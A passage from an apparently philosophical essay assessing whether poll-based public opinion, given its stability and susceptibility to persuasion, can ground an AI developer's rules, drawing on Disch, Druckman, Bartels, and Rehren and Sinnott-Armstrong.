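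Disch's argument succeeds against the demand that opinion exist before anyone asks for it, but it is weaker as a defense of raw poll answers. The senator has opponents, journalists question her, and parents can organize against her proposal or vote her out. But someone answering a questionnaire about chatbots sees one version of the issue and moves on to the next question. Another problem is that if leaders help create the preferences that people then judge them by, as Disch holds, it becomes harder to tell a leader who serves the public from one who has merely persuaded it.

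Stability is a doubtful sign of an opinion's quality, and Druckman's essay treats how it affects the value of public preferences as a question to work out. People can hold firm opinions because they ignore evidence. Bartels describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He adds that such errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics. People who change their minds when they learn a relevant fact have less stable opinions but are better informed.

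Premise 2 is therefore false if "lasting" means immune to reasons. A weaker version holds up, because a change without a reason gives a developer no guidance, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that most short-term changes in moral judgments happened without a reason. Opinions also need to last only about as long as the rule based on them. A developer that revises its rules every six months could survey the same people again each time and ask why any of their opinions changed.
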